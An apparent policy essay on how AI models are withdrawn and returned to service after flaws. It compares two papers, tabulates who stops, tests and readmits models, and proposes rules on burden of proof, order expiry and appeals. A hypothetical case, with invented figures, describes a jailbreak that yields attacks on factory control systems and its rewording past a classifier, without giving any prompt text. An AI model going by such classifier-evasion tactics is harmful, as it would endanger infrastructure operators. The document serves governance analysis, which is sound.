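Two research papers had addressed withdrawing and restoring models three years earlier. *Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, assigns the developer most of the work, from finding a flaw to restoring the repaired model. Before release, the developer should decide what would trigger a restriction and who may order one. The paper would ideally involve outside auditors but gives them no vote on the model's return. It also recommends that developers, standards bodies and regulators agree on a common industry approach.

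Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett were concerned with what happens at other companies. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), they propose five steps for dealing with a model that turns out to have dangerous capabilities:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
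4. The developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of its scheme. In the first, developers pause voluntarily, and only public pressure pushes them to do so. In the second, they agree in advance to pause together. In the third, one auditor tests the models of all participating developers, who promise to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

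A joint pause weakens an important commercial reason to resume early. If every developer stops related work, the one that found the flaw does not lose its place to a rival. But an agreement between competitors to stop work may break antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett treat as a serious obstacle. A legal requirement to pause would largely avoid that problem.

Neither paper sets a numerical threshold for resuming. O'Brien and colleagues' paper is more useful on the practical work of restoring a public model, since Alaga and Schuett focus mainly on research and development. Alaga and Schuett's paper is more useful when several products share a weakness, as Anthropic claimed of Fable 5 and its competitors. To handle jailbreaks, their scheme would have to be changed so that developers first agree on how severe a flaw must be to trigger a joint pause. Testers find jailbreaks so often that pausing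 after every one would keep the whole industry permanently offline.

### Dividing the work

The table compares several ways of dividing the decisions. None of them includes a full procedure for returning a model to service.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | Who tests the repair | Who lets the model return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in June 2026 | Commerce Department | Anthropic, with tests by CAISI | Commerce Department, then Anthropic |
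| White House Accord | The company | Its internal team and an external auditor | The company |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Amodei's November principles | An agency | Agencies or licensed testers | Not specified, but presumably the agency |
| *Coordinated Pausing*, shared-auditor version | Developers, by prior agreement | The shared auditor | Developers, once they reach the thresholds |

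One good reason to separate testing from the final decision is that testers can measure how many attacks succeed and what an attacker gains, but their expertise in jailbreaks does not give them the authority to decide how much danger other people should accept in return for a useful product. If testers also made the decision, they might present a judgement about acceptable risk as a technical result. Separation would also make interference easier to see, because an official who refused a model with excellent results would have to explain the refusal.

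The developer could approve its own repairs of minor flaws, while an agency decided on flaws that could seriously harm people outside the company. This would leave the agency with fewer cases, but a developer would be tempted to call its own flaws minor. An independent tester could therefore classify each flaw first, using published definitions.

The rules could also make it easier to stop a model than to restore it. A safety team might be able to order a short pause on its own, while a return after a serious flaw would need both a satisfactory test report and the agency's consent. This would make harmful returns less likely but cause more unnecessary interruptions.

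### Rules of procedure

Test results are often inconclusive, so the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the rules allow up to 2% of attacks to succeed, and tests show only that the true figure lies between 0.5% and 5%. The model stays offline if the developer must prove that it is safe enough, but returns to service if the agency must prove that it isn't. Neely says the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" will matter most in Anthropic's bill.

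It would be reasonable to require the agency to show that the flaw is serious, and then to require the developer, which holds most of the records, to show that the repair works. The developer should have to do this by passing specified tests, because it cannot prove that no other jailbreak exists.

In an emergency, officials may have to order a model withdrawn before they can meet the normal standard of evidence. Such an order should expire, perhaps after 14 days, unless the agency justifies a longer one. The June order against Fable 5 applied "until further notice", which put all the pressure on Anthropic. An expiry date would put some of that pressure on the agency to finish its investigation. Officials could get around this by renewing orders automatically, so each renewal should require new evidence or a judge's approval. A judge could also extend an order when testers have confirmed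 the danger but engineers have no fix.

The rules should say what happens when someone misses a deadline. A drug company may not restart a trial just because the FDA is late, which protects patients but leaves the company waiting. For an AI model, the consequence could depend on the stage. An emergency order would lapse if the agency failed to produce its evidence on time. Once the agency had shown a serious danger, the restriction would stay in place even if the check of the repair was late, but the developer could ask a court to set a date.

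A developer cannot respond to an agency's case against its model without seeing the evidence. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Anthropic said that the letter of 12 June "did not provide specific details" of the national security concern. An agency should give the company its evidence and the conditions for returning the model to service, and publish a version that omits anything an attacker could use. It should also explain why it readmits a model, so that other developers can learn what was good enough.

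An appeal must also be quicker than an ordinary lawsuit, as Legion's case over Fable 5 showed. A small panel of judges and technical experts could review an emergency order within days and see classified evidence if necessary. The panel should be able to consider both whether the agency had the legal power to impose the restriction and whether the evidence supports it. US export law mostly prevents courts from considering whether the evidence is sufficient.

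To treat developers equally, an agency has to test competing models for the same flaw before keeping one of them offline for long. The outcomes may still differ, because the same jailbreak can enable much more harm with a stronger model than with a weaker one. But if the harmful results are similar, the agency should restrict all the models or none. Restricting only some gives the other developers a commercial advantage without reducing the danger very much.

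A staged return lets some people use the model while testing continues, as happened with Mythos 5. But whoever selects the early users can give them an advantage over competitors. A bank that regains the model two weeks before its competitor, for example, can find and repair its vulnerabilities first. The agency should therefore publish the criteria for early access and let any organisation that meets them apply. It should also state what result would allow the next stage to begin, because a company might otherwise remain in a limited release for months without knowing why.

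### One finding under two procedures

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a researcher finds a prompt that makes a public model write working attacks on factory control systems. Attackers try the technique 200 times a day and succeed half the time, getting 100 harmful outputs a day. By day 10, engineers have trained a classifier that stops the original prompt. Attackers reword it and still get 30 harmful outputs a day. Once someone discovers the rewording, engineers need another ten days to train a second classifier, which leaves two harmful outputs a day.

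In the first procedure, the developer alone decides whether the model returns to service, and an external auditor visits on a fixed schedule. In the second, an agency can restrict the model for 14 days, an independent verifier tests each repair immediately, and the agency decides whether the model returns. The vetted users who keep access do not misuse the model.

| | Developer decides | Agency decides |
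|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Model stays in service | Only vetted users keep access |
| Day 10 | Developer installs the first classifier and treats the flaw as fixed | Verifier begins testing the first classifier |
| Day 14 | No change | Verifier reports the reworded prompt, and the agency extends the restriction |
| Day 25 | No change | Second classifier passes, and everyone regains access |
| Day 40 | Auditor finds the reworded prompt | Model in service |
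| Day 50 | Developer installs the second classifier | Model in service |
| Harmful outputs by day 50 | 2,200 | 150 |
| Days without access for ordinary users | 0 | 24 |

The agency's procedure prevents 2,050 harmful outputs but leaves ordinary users without the service for 24 days. If each lost day costs them $100,000, the total is $2.4 million. The procedure is then worth the cost if a harmful output adds more than about $1,200 of expected damage on average.

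Suppose instead that the verifier finds by day 14 that attackers can get the same outputs just as easily from other models. The outputs then add no damage, and the developer was right to keep its model in service. The agency has no grounds to extend the order, so it expires after 13 days of lost service, which cost $1.3 million. Under an open-ended order, users might have had to wait for a second classifier that would not have made anyone safer.

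Part of the difference in the first case comes from the auditor's late visit. If an embedded evaluator had tested the first classifier on day 10 and the developer had acted on the result, the model would have produced about 1,470 harmful outputs instead of 2,200, with no loss of service to users. Most of the remaining difference comes from leaving the model in service while engineers repair it, so even a very good evaluator could not remove it.
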